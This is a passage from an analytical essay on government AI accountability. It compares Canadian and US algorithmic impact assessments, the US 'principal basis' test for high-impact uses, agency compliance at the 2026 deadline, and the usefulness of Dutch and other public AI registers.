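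Selbst, writing about companies, argued that a regulator depends on their cooperation because much of the information it needs is known only to the developers. This gives companies considerable discretion over how they carry out an assessment, and he argued that the profit motive and fear of liability will lead some to use that discretion to weaken the requirement. He expected this to make early design changes difficult to achieve in the short term. But he thought the record could be useful even without full compliance, and that industry attitudes might improve over time.

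Government agencies do not have profits to protect, but they have deadlines, and a written admission that a system may hurt people can reappear in a lawsuit. If Selbst's argument carries over to them, it has several implications for practice:

- Assessments that start during design should change more projects than those completed just before launch.
- Assessments of finished commercial products should change little, because the vendor has already made most of the decisions.
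- Answers should be vaguest where a frank one would create legal trouble.
- Even mediocre assessments should give auditors something to work with.

The pay assistant's assessment illustrates the last of these. The department reported that the assistant had cut the time staff spent on a case by an average of 22 percent, but also that it was running the tool on synthetic data. An auditor could ask how the department measured the reduction and whether it held for real cases. But when American assessments stay inside the agency, they can inform officials and perhaps inspectors, but not researchers or campaign groups.

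### Impacts and harms

A complete and honest assessment can still cover the wrong things. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues drew on the history of impact assessment in other fields to distinguish impacts from harms. A harm is something people experience, such as losing their home after a benefit stops. An impact is a construct that assessors use to represent harms so that an organisation can evaluate and act on them, such as a rate of wrongful refusals. Every assessment has to translate harms into impacts, and they warn that organisations may choose impacts that are easy for them to understand but too far removed from what people suffer. They recommend defining impacts as close to the harms as possible, and involving affected communities as well as several kinds of experts.

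The pay assistant's assessment fits this concern. Federal employees with unresolved pay problems have the most at stake, but the department justified its answer on health and well-being by saying that the assistant would relieve its own pay staff of repetitive work and improve their job satisfaction. On economic interests, it selected "little to no impact" and wrote about efficiency and cost savings. It did not discuss in either answer what would happen to an employee if pay staff followed bad advice from the assistant. It explained elsewhere that staff can correct a wrong transaction, but an employee may have missed a rent payment by then.

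Public Services and Procurement Canada later revised the assessment, when it planned to move from synthetic to real data. It still answered that there would be no impact on rights and freedoms, and changed only one word of the explanation, replacing "synthetic" with "production". The raw score stayed at 54, which may be defensible because the first version had already counted points for personal information. But the department needed to explain its answer on rights and freedoms more fully, because production data, unlike synthetic data, can affect a real employee's pay.

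One assessment cannot show how common this is. But if Metcalf, Moss and colleagues are right, adding questions will not help much as long as the same people answer them. We should also expect many complaints about a system to be about problems missing from its assessment, especially if the team did not consult the people affected.

Selbst's advice partly conflicts with this. He wants documentation requirements to fit how developers already work, so that they will cooperate, but the measures that fit most easily may be the furthest from people's experience. A department could reconcile the two by letting developers document the system in their own terms and asking clients, or groups that represent them, to list the possible harms.

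Departments could also check their lists against experience. The Canadian proposals of November 2024 included a duty to document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrule a system, and to use these records to correct problems. For the pay assistant, a department could compare the first year's complaints with the harms in its assessment. If most complaints were about wrong or late pay, it would know that staff satisfaction had been the wrong thing to assess.

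## Whether impact assessments are carried out, and how well

An agency that must assess a system before using it may do so on time, finish late, decide that the rule does not cover the system, or ignore the rule. To tell these apart, outsiders need to know how many systems the rule covers and how many of those have been assessed. In Canada, outsiders can read finished assessments but cannot easily tell how many systems need one. In the United States, they can count the uses labeled high-impact, but agencies decide which uses get that label and do not have to publish the assessments.

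### Canada

Canadian departments were slow to start using the impact assessment questionnaire. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early article on the questionnaire, cited a newspaper report that the government had received only one completed assessment, from the Treasury Board. By August 2024, agencies including the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had used it, according to the World Privacy Forum.

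Canada requires impact assessments only for systems involved in administrative decisions, but its AI register lists 409 systems of every kind, including many that presumably search documents or draft text without affecting anyone's rights. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would therefore understate the completion rate.

The number of systems that use personal information is a better denominator than the whole register, because most decisions about a person's benefit or visa require such information. About 21 percent of the 409 registered systems, or 86, use it. A hypothetical 40 published assessments would equal 10 percent of the register but 47 percent of the systems that use personal information.

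The second figure would also be unreliable. A system for licensing companies may use no personal information, a staff archive may hold a lot of it without being used to make decisions, and some assessments may cover rule-based software that does not belong in an AI register. Departments could resolve this by linking each register entry to its assessment or stating why the system needs none.

Research Money reported early criticisms that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate systems and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. Both seem fair, given that the department answered a question about health and well-being in the pay assistant's assessment by describing its own staff's job satisfaction. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written for consultations, listed peer review, periodic review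 and the timing of an assessment's release among the directive's challenges and risks. Timing matters because a group that first sees an assessment after launch has little chance of influencing the design.

### Which American uses need an assessment

In the United States, an agency must write an impact assessment if its use of AI is high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or certain other interests, such as access to jobs and public services. The agency must also test the AI before deployment, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight, offer a route to appeal, and give users and the public a way to send feedback.

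The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of that determination, as far as the law allows.

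The list restricts agencies less than it seems to, because it covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the 15 areas. The list includes decisions about benefits, for example, but does not settle whether a particular tool is a principal basis for them. An agency that regards its tool as a mere aid to officials can argue that the presumption never applied.

The previous rules, set out in the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), may have been wider on this point. Brookings gives the old test as whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, finds "principal basis" in the old definition too. Both accounts can be right, because the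 rules had both a definition and a list of presumed uses, and the wider phrase seems to belong to the list. If so, the 2024 presumption applied to a tool that significantly influenced a benefit decision, and the 2025 presumption applies only if the tool was a principal basis for it.

The Office of Management and Budget says a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in one of the listed areas without its output being a principal basis for the result. Many agencies have relied on that distinction.

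Agencies can also avoid some or all of the practices without disputing the label:

- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.
- The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must certify the waiver again each year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

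Waivers have been rare. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 agency compliance plans and found none that reported an approved waiver. The Energy Department's 2026 inventory listed one, for a document search tool at the Los Alamos laboratory, but the department had labelled the tool not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Waivers may be rare partly because an agency that is unsure whether it can comply may find it easier to conclude that the tool is not a principal basis for any decision than to seek a waiver and renew it every year.

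### The 445 labelled uses and the 110 exempted ones

Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact in the 2025 inventory. According to Government Executive (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of them, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice assistant for its call centres. NASA labelled only one of its 425 uses high-impact, and told FedScoop that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of its AI in research. The Department of Health and Human Services, which has the largest inventory, also labelled only a small share.

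The number of uses subject to the stricter rules rose from 351 in 2024, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5 percent to 12.3 percent. Part of the fall occurred because NASA chose to list hundreds of research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14 percent (444 of 3,186). The rest of the fall could reflect narrower criteria, more low-risk tools or more lenient labelling, but it is not possible to distinguish these from the totals alone.

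Following individual uses from one year to the next gives better evidence. Brookings matched uses by agency and name and found that, of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 (about 15 percent) lost it. Das and colleagues' matching showed a similar loss of 16 percent (44 of 272), so the rate is probably about right. Eight uses in the Brookings sample gained a label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

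Most flagged uses therefore kept their label, but nine of the 32 that lost it were Justice Department tools for law enforcement, including machine learning that triages threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Even if an official decides for herself which threats to pursue, a threat that the tool ranks low may wait longer for her attention or never receive it.

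Agencies determined that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they were presumed to be. Adding the 445 labelled high-impact gives 555. Some of the 445 are not on the presumed list, so agencies set aside the presumption for at least 110/555, or about one in five, of the uses to which they thought it applied. That rate would be reasonable if each determination described how officials use the tool, but the Justice Department justified 32 of the 110 with the same single sentence.

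### Extensions and unfinished assessments

The 2024 rules set an earlier deadline of 1 December 2024, by which agencies had to adopt the required safeguards or stop using the AI. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) reports that by mid-December agencies had identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and OMB had granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of them (91 percent). OMB considered why each agency had missed the deadline, how it would reduce the risks in the meantime, and whether switching the AI off would interrupt critical services.

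Despite this high rate of extensions, agencies had put many of the safeguards in place. Clare Martorana, then the government's chief information officer, reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Martorana (2025) also reported, in *AI in Action*, that nearly half of the uses that affected rights had an established process for appealing or opting out. A use needed an extension if it lacked any one safeguard. If agencies had assessed more than 80 percent of the 227 uses, at most 45 lacked an assessment, so at least 161 of the 206 extensions went to uses that had an assessment but lacked another safeguard.

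These figures come from the agencies, and nobody outside government could check the quality of the assessments. They suggest that independent evaluations and appeal processes are harder to provide than written assessments. Fewer uses had an independent evaluation, and fewer still had an appeal process, which requires staff to answer members of the public for as long as the tool is in use.

The 2025 memorandum replaced these rules and gave agencies until 3 April 2026, so an agency with an unfinished assessment in December 2024 had 16 months beyond the original deadline. Brookings found that near the end of that period, more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in deployment still lacked some of the required risk management information. This figure doesn't show how many assessments were missing. VA, which had nearly half of all high-impact uses, still had many blank answers in the files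 that Brookings analysed.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) reported that it had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact AI uses, and that fail-safes and continuous monitoring were still in progress, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. All nine were law enforcement tools that the bureau had already deployed, according to FedScoop (2026). Other parts of the Justice Department reported similar delays.

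The FBI was not in breach at that point, since the deadline had not passed. But an assessment written after deployment comes too late to change the design or stop the purchase. The bureau has also continued to add tools. FedScoop (2026) reports that in August 2026 its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, put the number of approved uses at 139 and expected some to be high-impact. The public inventory from January lists 50. Some of the others may be exempt or not yet in use, but outsiders cannot tell whether the bureau has assessed them.

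Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces with a database. Agents were already using it in January 2026, but according to the inventory entry that FedScoop described, the agency was still working on the app's impact assessment and had yet to identify its potential impacts. A wrong match can have severe consequences for the person photographed, so agencies ought to assess tools like this before using them.

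### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and checked their inventories. The table gives the main results.

| Agency | What it did or reported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance and paused or ended any use that fell short | Only one use has the label, a tool that removes personal information |
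| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others to an earlier stage or retired them | The assessments behind the answers |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short and reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use | The inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in pilot | No information on appeals for the other two |
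| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot at the Oak Ridge laboratory as not high-impact | No explanation to FedScoop |
| General Services Administration | Reported that it had not had to end any use | Its inventory has no risk levels |
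| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update at the time | Whether their high-impact uses complied |

The deadline clearly had some effect. VA published answers that had been missing, and several agencies retired or paused tools, which the memorandum requires when a tool does not meet its requirements. Some of the new labels also seem reasonable. For example, an assistant that helps laboratory staff write documents is unlikely to be the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights.

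But a completed field is only an agency's statement that it has done something. VA may have had the safeguards all along without reporting them, or it may have produced 90 sets of answers in about three months. Readers could tell which if they could see the assessments, with their dates and the independent reviewer's comments. The Labor Department, for example, has its own assessment form, but Langevin notes that the assessments do not appear to be public.

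The review may also be weaker than before. According to Langevin's comparison of the two sets of rules, the 2024 version required an evaluation by the chief AI officer or an advisory board, while the new rules allow any reviewer inside the agency who did not work on the AI. The new rules also drop the right to opt out of some AI decisions and the duty to notify the public in plain language.

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late. It had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had by then filled in most of the missing risk management sections. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found several changes that reduced what the public could learn:

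- Customs and Border Protection changed a tool for confirming travellers' identity from high-impact to presumed high-impact but not. It gave no reason and erased the risk management answers it had previously published.
- ICE moved a licence plate tool back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It removed the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
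- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

The licence plate tool best shows how an agency can use the pilot exemption. A real pilot is a small-scale test that an agency runs before relying on a tool. If the agency has already relied on the tool for months without finishing its safeguards, calling it a pilot changes the agency's obligations but may not affect drivers at all. ICE may also have reduced the tool's scale, which would make the pilot label accurate, but nothing in the entry indicates that it did.

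Not all the changes went in this direction. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that the tool could contribute to someone being unable to travel. ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One, the Hurricane Score, rated immigrants' risk of absconding, and the other screened job applicants' résumés. Homeland Security did not explain why it retired them, so it is unclear whether the safeguards were a factor.

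### Hiring tools

The argument over "principal basis" is most detailed for hiring. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that several common uses are generally not high-impact. The office consulted OMB, but agencies remain responsible for their own determinations. The uses include uncontroversial ones such as drafting job announcements, but also screening résumés, proposing which applicants are unqualified, and scoring and ranking candidates, provided certain conditions hold.

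Under the memo, whether a tool is a principal basis for a decision depends on what actually justifies the decision. Suppose a tool summarises an applicant's work history and finds that she lacks a required year of experience. If an official reads her application, checks it against the requirement and records a reason based on the documents, the tool is not a principal basis, because the official's own judgement justifies the rejection. If the official merely restates the tool's reason, the tool is a principal basis and all the minimum practices apply, even though a person formally approved the result. For scores, the official must also be able to trace each one to the agreed criteria and the applicant's own answers.

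This is a better test than asking whether a human is involved, which the memo explicitly rejects as a test. The memo also provides template wording for agencies to fill in with the facts of their own workflow, which should produce better explanations than the Justice Department's repeated sentence. Other rules still apply to an exempt tool, including those on accessibility, privacy and veterans' preference.

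The exemption depends on how officials behave once the tool is in use. If a vacancy attracts 500 applications and each takes six minutes to read, reading them all takes 50 hours. Relying on one-minute summaries would take a little over eight. Most of that saving comes from not reading the applications, but the exemption requires the official to review the whole package. A tool that points to the relevant page can save some time without replacing the official's judgement, but probably less than the 42 hours saved by relying on summaries.

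An agency can find out which of these is happening by giving officials a sample of applications without the tool's output and comparing their conclusions with the tool's, or by counting how often they reject its recommendations. The memo calls for sampling and quality checks, and for agencies to revisit a determination if audits show that review is not working. But monitoring for adverse impacts is one of the minimum practices, which do not apply to exempt tools. An agency that exempts a tool because officials review its output carefully therefore has a weaker duty to check that they do.

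The Office of Personnel Management, by contrast, complains in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies have been "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions. He objected most to the treatment of tools that assess individual applicants, because a summary or recommendation can strongly influence the outcome without formally deciding it.

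### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, published an advisory that casts doubt on that claim. The agency had no working process for identifying high-impact uses, and its AI governance board had not met. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes the main example, a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans.

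The agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for the pilot in January and said in July that it was expanding the work, but the pilot was not in its inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

The inspector general has the better argument under the memorandum's text, because the list of presumed uses includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The managers could still argue that investigators, not the model, decide whom to pursue, or that a limited pilot is exempt. But they would need facts about how investigators use the flags or how small the pilot is. Neither argument would excuse leaving the tool out of the inventory, since agencies must list a use from the development stage onwards.

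The case also shows that a report of "none" can mean little. The agency posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and that May GAO recommended that it establish procedures for meeting the reporting requirements. The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a process to identify high-impact uses. The inventory did not mention the pilot, so outsiders could not have used it to settle the dispute, and someone with access to the agency's managers had to ask them.

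### Is the label too narrow?

There are good reasons to keep the label narrow. The seven practices take time and expertise, and some agencies have little of either. If every tool that touches a decision needed all seven, officials might spend as much effort on document search as on face recognition, and overloaded reviewers would probably approve forms without reading them. The 206 extensions suggest that agencies were already struggling under the 2024 rules. Delay also harms people, such as an applicant who waits three months for an answer. A tool without the label must still comply with privacy and discrimination law.

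Critics say "principal basis" is the wrong threshold, though they do not generally want to ban the tools. Sorelle Friedler, the former White House adviser, told FedScoop that high-impact AI usually informs a person, so it can be very hard to tell whether it is a principal basis for the decision. She said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The memorandum partly supports her. In a separate section on risk, the Office of Management and Budget recognises that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, and when the people involved do not know how much it influenced them.

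Agencies' incentives strengthen the critics' case. If an agency keeps the label on a tool, it has to test, assess and monitor the tool, and may have to switch it off. Removing the label requires a written explanation at most. The chief AI officer, who tracks these determinations, is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that Dutch government organisations have a similar incentive, so the problem is not unique to the American wording.

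About 85 percent of the uses that researchers could follow kept their label, and VA applied it to 215 uses when it could have argued that clinicians make the decisions. These figures do not support the strongest version of the criticism, that agencies are escaping the rules wholesale. They also do not show whether the remaining changes were correct, because that depends on how officials use each tool. The evidence on timing is more conclusive. The FBI and ICE were using tools with serious consequences for individuals before anyone had finished assessing them, and the rules allowed this for two years.

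The two sides are arguing over a single label that determines both whether an agency must write an assessment and whether it must adopt all the other safeguards. Separating these two requirements would meet most of the objections. Any tool that informs a decision about a person could require a short published assessment of what the tool does, whom it could hurt and how officials use its output. Only tools that are a principal basis for the decision would need the full set of safeguards. Canada's questionnaire already works roughly this way. Separate assessments also seem feasible on a large scale in the United States. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that impact assessments had been completed for all of the agency's uses, including the hundreds that turned out not to be high-impact.

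## Who uses the registers and assessments

### The dispute over the first eight entries

On 28 September 2020, Helsinki and Amsterdam announced their AI registers, Helsinki's with five entries and Amsterdam's with three. Within a month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He liked that the cities treated AI as an ordinary utility, under the same rules as their other services, and that each entry gave residents a responsible person and a way to send feedback. He thought other cities could copy the idea and learn which tools worked. He also thought it did not matter whether anyone checked the registers, because officials would behave better if they knew that "someone may be watching". He was more cautious about trust, which he thought would also require accountability and a say for residents before a city deployed a system.

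Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, used fieldwork in the Netherlands to argue that this praise was premature. The Amsterdam entries covered parking control, the sorting of complaints about public space, and a tool that estimated which homes people were illegally letting to tourists. Neither city had listed any welfare or law enforcement systems, although a coalition of Dutch campaigners had recently won a court case against a national system for detecting welfare fraud. Amsterdam's register covered only the municipality's own systems, so it left out commercial cars that scanned the same streets and police trials of face recognition in the same places. During 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's homepage without a clear explanation, including one for a camera system that monitored social distancing.

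Cath and Jansen called the result "ethics theater", comparing it to visible security measures that reassure people without making them safer. In their view, a list of harmless tools makes AI in general look harmless and distracts from whether a city should use AI at all. They still considered the registers a laudable first step.

They call most of the entries "uncontentious", which is a little too mild for the holiday-letting tool, because a household it flags may face an investigation. They also predicted that the most sensitive systems would be left out, and this has partly come true, since Dutch agencies can still withhold algorithms that select people for fraud checks.

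This dispute is hard to settle partly because supporters of registers often make three claims at once: that registers inform the public, raise trust and help overseers. The British *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, for example, cites scrutiny, public awareness and trust as reasons to publish records. But these aims can conflict. If a benefits office disclosed that 86 percent of the people its fraud tool flags are honest, claimants would be better informed and auditors would have something to investigate, but trust in the tool would rightly fall. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a pitch to British local authorities, says the standard lets them "tell [their] own story" about a tool. An office that wants to win trust has a reason to leave out the 86 percent figure.

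### What Dutch overseers think of the registers

The best evidence on overseers is Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025). She analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, some from public organisations that produce registers and others from the oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might use them. She found that organisations disclose information selectively, and that neither the authorities nor the watchdogs currently find the registers useful. She saw a potential disciplining effect on the organisations, and concluded that registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for them rather than a meaningful tool for transparency.

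Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish what percentage of overseers would agree. But the interviewees have the most reason to read a register, so the fact that they don't find it useful is strong evidence against the third claim.

An earlier stage of the research suggests why. In 2023, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet quoted an interviewee who recalled that the register was originally meant to let citizens check that algorithms did not discriminate unlawfully. The goal had since become "more transparency", which was too vague for the interviewee to say what information it required. Other complaints were that registers had no clear audience and that nobody monitored them. One interviewee did find registers modestly useful for learning whether an organisation was running algorithms at all.

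Civil servants have been somewhat more hopeful. For *The rise of algorithm registers in public administrations*, Reinhardt (2023) interviewed officials at agencies with registers and found problems that limited the registers' influence on accountability, but also potential to increase it.

The Dutch government's user research reached a similar result. For ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), which the interior ministry commissioned, a researcher held 43 conversations with 50 people in May and June 2023. Eight were with oversight authorities, eight with specialists, six with campaign groups and only four with citizens. The researcher watched the participants click through the national register.

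| View or wish | People, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Aims and audiences are unclear, and the register achieves none of its possible aims | 31 |
| The register is not yet very useful | 28 |
| The texts are hard to read, with too much jargon | 28 |
| It is a good initiative | 27 |
| The number of registered algorithms is worryingly low | 24 |
| Contact details should be compulsory | 18 |
| People should be able to see the decision rules and how an algorithm used their own data | 13 |
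| A decision letter should refer to the algorithm involved | 8 |

These figures count the people who raised a point, and they may understate agreement because not everyone answered every question. The register had only about 120 entries at the time, and the complaint about the number of entries is now out of date. The complaint about aims and audiences is more serious because adding entries doesn't resolve it.

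### The disciplining effect

The disciplining effect is an improvement in how an agency runs its algorithms because it has to describe them in public. For a benefits office with a fraud tool, it could work like this:

1. **Taking stock.** The office has to find out which tools it runs, including old ones that only the IT staff remember.
2. **Naming an owner.** Someone has to answer for the entry. If nobody is responsible for the fraud tool, the office has to appoint somebody.
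3. **Noticing missing safeguards.** The new owner reaches the fields on human review and impact assessment, and finds that she has nothing to write in them.
4. **Repairing or leaving the gap.** She arranges the missing assessment, or she leaves the field blank and publishes anyway.

The first three steps improve what the office knows, but only a repair at the fourth step makes the tool any safer for claimants.

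Agencies do much of the work on a register before publication. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet describe a sequence of inventory, risk classification, internal registration, review, publication and maintenance. An agency could therefore find a problem in a system it never publishes, which would make selective disclosure less damaging. They also found that some organisations saw the register as a governance mechanism, while others saw it as "just an endpoint". Organisations in the second group will probably fill in the form after they have made the important decisions, when doing so is least likely to change anything.

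The evidence for the early steps is reasonable. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet found positive effects including awareness, better decision-making, risk identification and compliance, and people in ICTU's study also thought registering raised awareness inside organisations. In 2023 the state secretary told the Tweede Kamer that registration was slow partly because it involved taking inventory and assigning responsibilities, so at least some agencies had not done this work before.

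There is less evidence that registers and assessments lead organisations to fix their algorithms. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, a summary of Nieuwenhuizen's dissertation, states that organisations often improve their algorithmic processes because they have to provide insight into them. Her article calls this effect only "potential". One interviewee in the 2023 presentation only predicted it: "I think this disciplining effect would also apply to algorithms".

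An episode in June 2023 suggests that actual readers matter more than Floridi allowed. The Dutch broadcaster NOS published a critical report on the register, noting that some entries had blank fields, and two members of parliament sent the state secretary questions about it. In her answer, about two weeks after the report, she wrote that some organisations had already improved their entries and that others, including the city of Utrecht, were going to. She did not say that the report was the cause, though it probably helped. If so, the agencies responded to people who had read the register, after failing to fill in the fields when they knew only that someone might read it. The improvements she described were to the entries, not the algorithms.

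The register's effect is also hard to separate from that of other developments in those years. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), a later state secretary reported growing awareness and maturity in how government uses algorithms. He credited the register, along with a government framework for algorithms, the human rights assessment IAMA and the EU's AI Act.

Researchers could test whether joining the register changes how organisations manage their algorithms, because organisations joined at different times. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows an increase from 471 affiliated organisations in July 2025 to 513 in June 2026. For each new member, researchers could count the tools it assessed, changed or withdrew in the year before joining and the year after, then compare the difference with that at similar organisations that had not joined. An increase only among new members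 would be much better evidence than interviews, though organisations that choose to join may already be more careful.

The agencies that most need oversight can also be reluctant to register their sensitive algorithms. Seven people in ICTU's study wondered why an agency would publish such an algorithm at all, since doing so mostly brings questions and possibly trouble. An agency that reasons this way will register its parking software but not its fraud tool.

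### What different readers need

Rotterdam's court of auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a study design with a preliminary map, proposes a way to find out. It concerns Avola, the software that helps Rotterdam's caseworkers apply the rules on welfare eligibility. In the planned workshops, municipal staff and civil society groups would try to map how the city controls Avola: who gives instructions, who reports problems and who can intervene. The parts a group could not reconstruct would show what information the group cannot get from the register.

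The design distinguishes two reasons for omitting something from an entry. "Information hiding" removes complexity that a reader doesn't need, and "information neglect" disregards details that someone has judged irrelevant. A welfare applicant, for example, can do without Avola's code, but she needs to know that a caseworker may depart from its result, because that affects what she should say in an objection.

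As a remedy, the study proposes treating a register as a gateway. An entry would not have to be complete, but it would direct each kind of reader to more detailed information held elsewhere in the organisation. This is sensible and would spare officials from writing one text for everybody, but it depends on the quality of the more detailed documents. In one of the assessments of Avola, for example, officials had written that errors were too marginal to count.

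ICTU's results suggest that two versions of an entry might be enough. The researcher expected differences between nine groups of users but found a relevant one only between citizens and professionals. Many professionals wanted to download and filter data, and specialists in particular wanted the source code. Twenty people questioned whether a register should be based on individual algorithms at all, and suggested basing it on the whole chain of decisions instead. Such a register would suit an auditor, who needs to know what happens to a case after the tool has flagged it.

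Citizens' more basic problem is finding the right entry. People with a complaint often know which organisation they are dealing with, but not what its algorithm is called. In 2023 the register's search function returned results for "parkeer" but not for "parkeren", the Dutch for "to park". Many participants could not find the full list of algorithms without the researcher's help. The request for a reference in the decision letter therefore seems the most useful in the table, even though only eight people made it. With a link in the letter, a claimant would not have to search the register or even know that it exists.

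### How many people look

In July 2023, the state secretary told parliament that just over 10,000 people had visited the national register since it opened in December 2022, an average of 400 a week. This is the best public figure on readership, though it excludes separate registers such as Amsterdam's. Even if every visitor had been a different Dutch resident, that would be about 0.06 percent of the population, and some were surely officials, researchers and journalists.

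Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that 9 percent of the population had heard of the register in 2023. That would be about 1.6 million people, roughly 160 times the number who had visited it by July, so publicity alone is unlikely to get many people to read it. The register now has more than ten times as many entries and probably more visitors too, but the early figures are weak evidence that it informs the public directly.

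British research helps to explain the lack of interest. For BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), researchers recruited 36 people, of whom 32 completed the study. Participants spent four weeks in online discussions of algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, and designed sample records. They wanted all the information to be public in principle, but expected to look at it only if they had a problem. Otherwise they expected experts such as journalists and researchers to examine the records for them and raise concerns.

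The group was diverse but too small to represent the British public. Still, the expectation is reasonable, since few people read the safety files of the bridges they cross. It becomes a problem if the experts don't find the records useful either, as Nieuwenhuizen found in the Netherlands, because the public would then be relying on people who have mostly stopped using them.

Some intermediaries could read entries on behalf of individuals. *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, training material from the Amsterdam research institute Waag, advises people who help clients with digital services to look up the algorithm that affected a client and read about its purpose and safeguards. An adviser who handles many similar cases has more reason to learn how the register works than a claimant who will need it once. The training material does not show whether advisers follow this advice.

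### Whether registers raise trust

BritainThinks concluded that published records could slightly increase public understanding and trust. Signs, letters or local announcements would probably do more, because few people would know to look for a record. Participants most wanted these notices to tell them what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it and how to ask a question.

Experiments on trust have mostly tested information about a particular decision or tool. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared two parts of transparency, giving outsiders access to the algorithm and giving people an explanation of its decision. Explanations increased trust more than access did, but the effects varied with the kind of decision. Zijlstra (2023), in a thesis at Leiden University, found that access and explanations both increased trust in institutions. In *Explanations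 Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations increased trust in two experiments on a police system.

Registers mainly provide the access that Grimmelikhuijsen found less effective. They describe a system in general, but a person whose application has failed wants to know why. Researchers also give the information to participants in an experiment, whereas most of the public never opens a register. If reading an entry raised someone's trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 0.06 percent of the population read one, average trust would rise by 10 × 0.0006 = 0.006 points. A register could still affect trust indirectly, for example through news coverage or by improving the algorithms, but these experiments do not measure that.

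Britain's Government Digital Service reports on its public roadmap that in March 2026 it "analysed published records" to determine how well the government's records increase understanding of, and trust in, its algorithmic tools. The roadmap does not include the results or further details of the method.

If the evaluation only analysed records, it could establish whether they are complete and readable, but not whether anyone understood them or trusted the government more because of them. To find that out, the service would have to ask people. It could show a record to a random half of a sample and nothing to the other half, then ask everyone what the tool does and whether they trust it.

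Higher trust would be a good result only if the tool deserved it. A better experiment would use records for two tools, one well tested and one that is wrong about most of the people it flags. Useful records should raise trust in the first tool and lower it in the second. If trust rose equally in both, the records would be reassuring people without informing them, as Cath and Jansen feared.

### Campaigners, researchers and legislators

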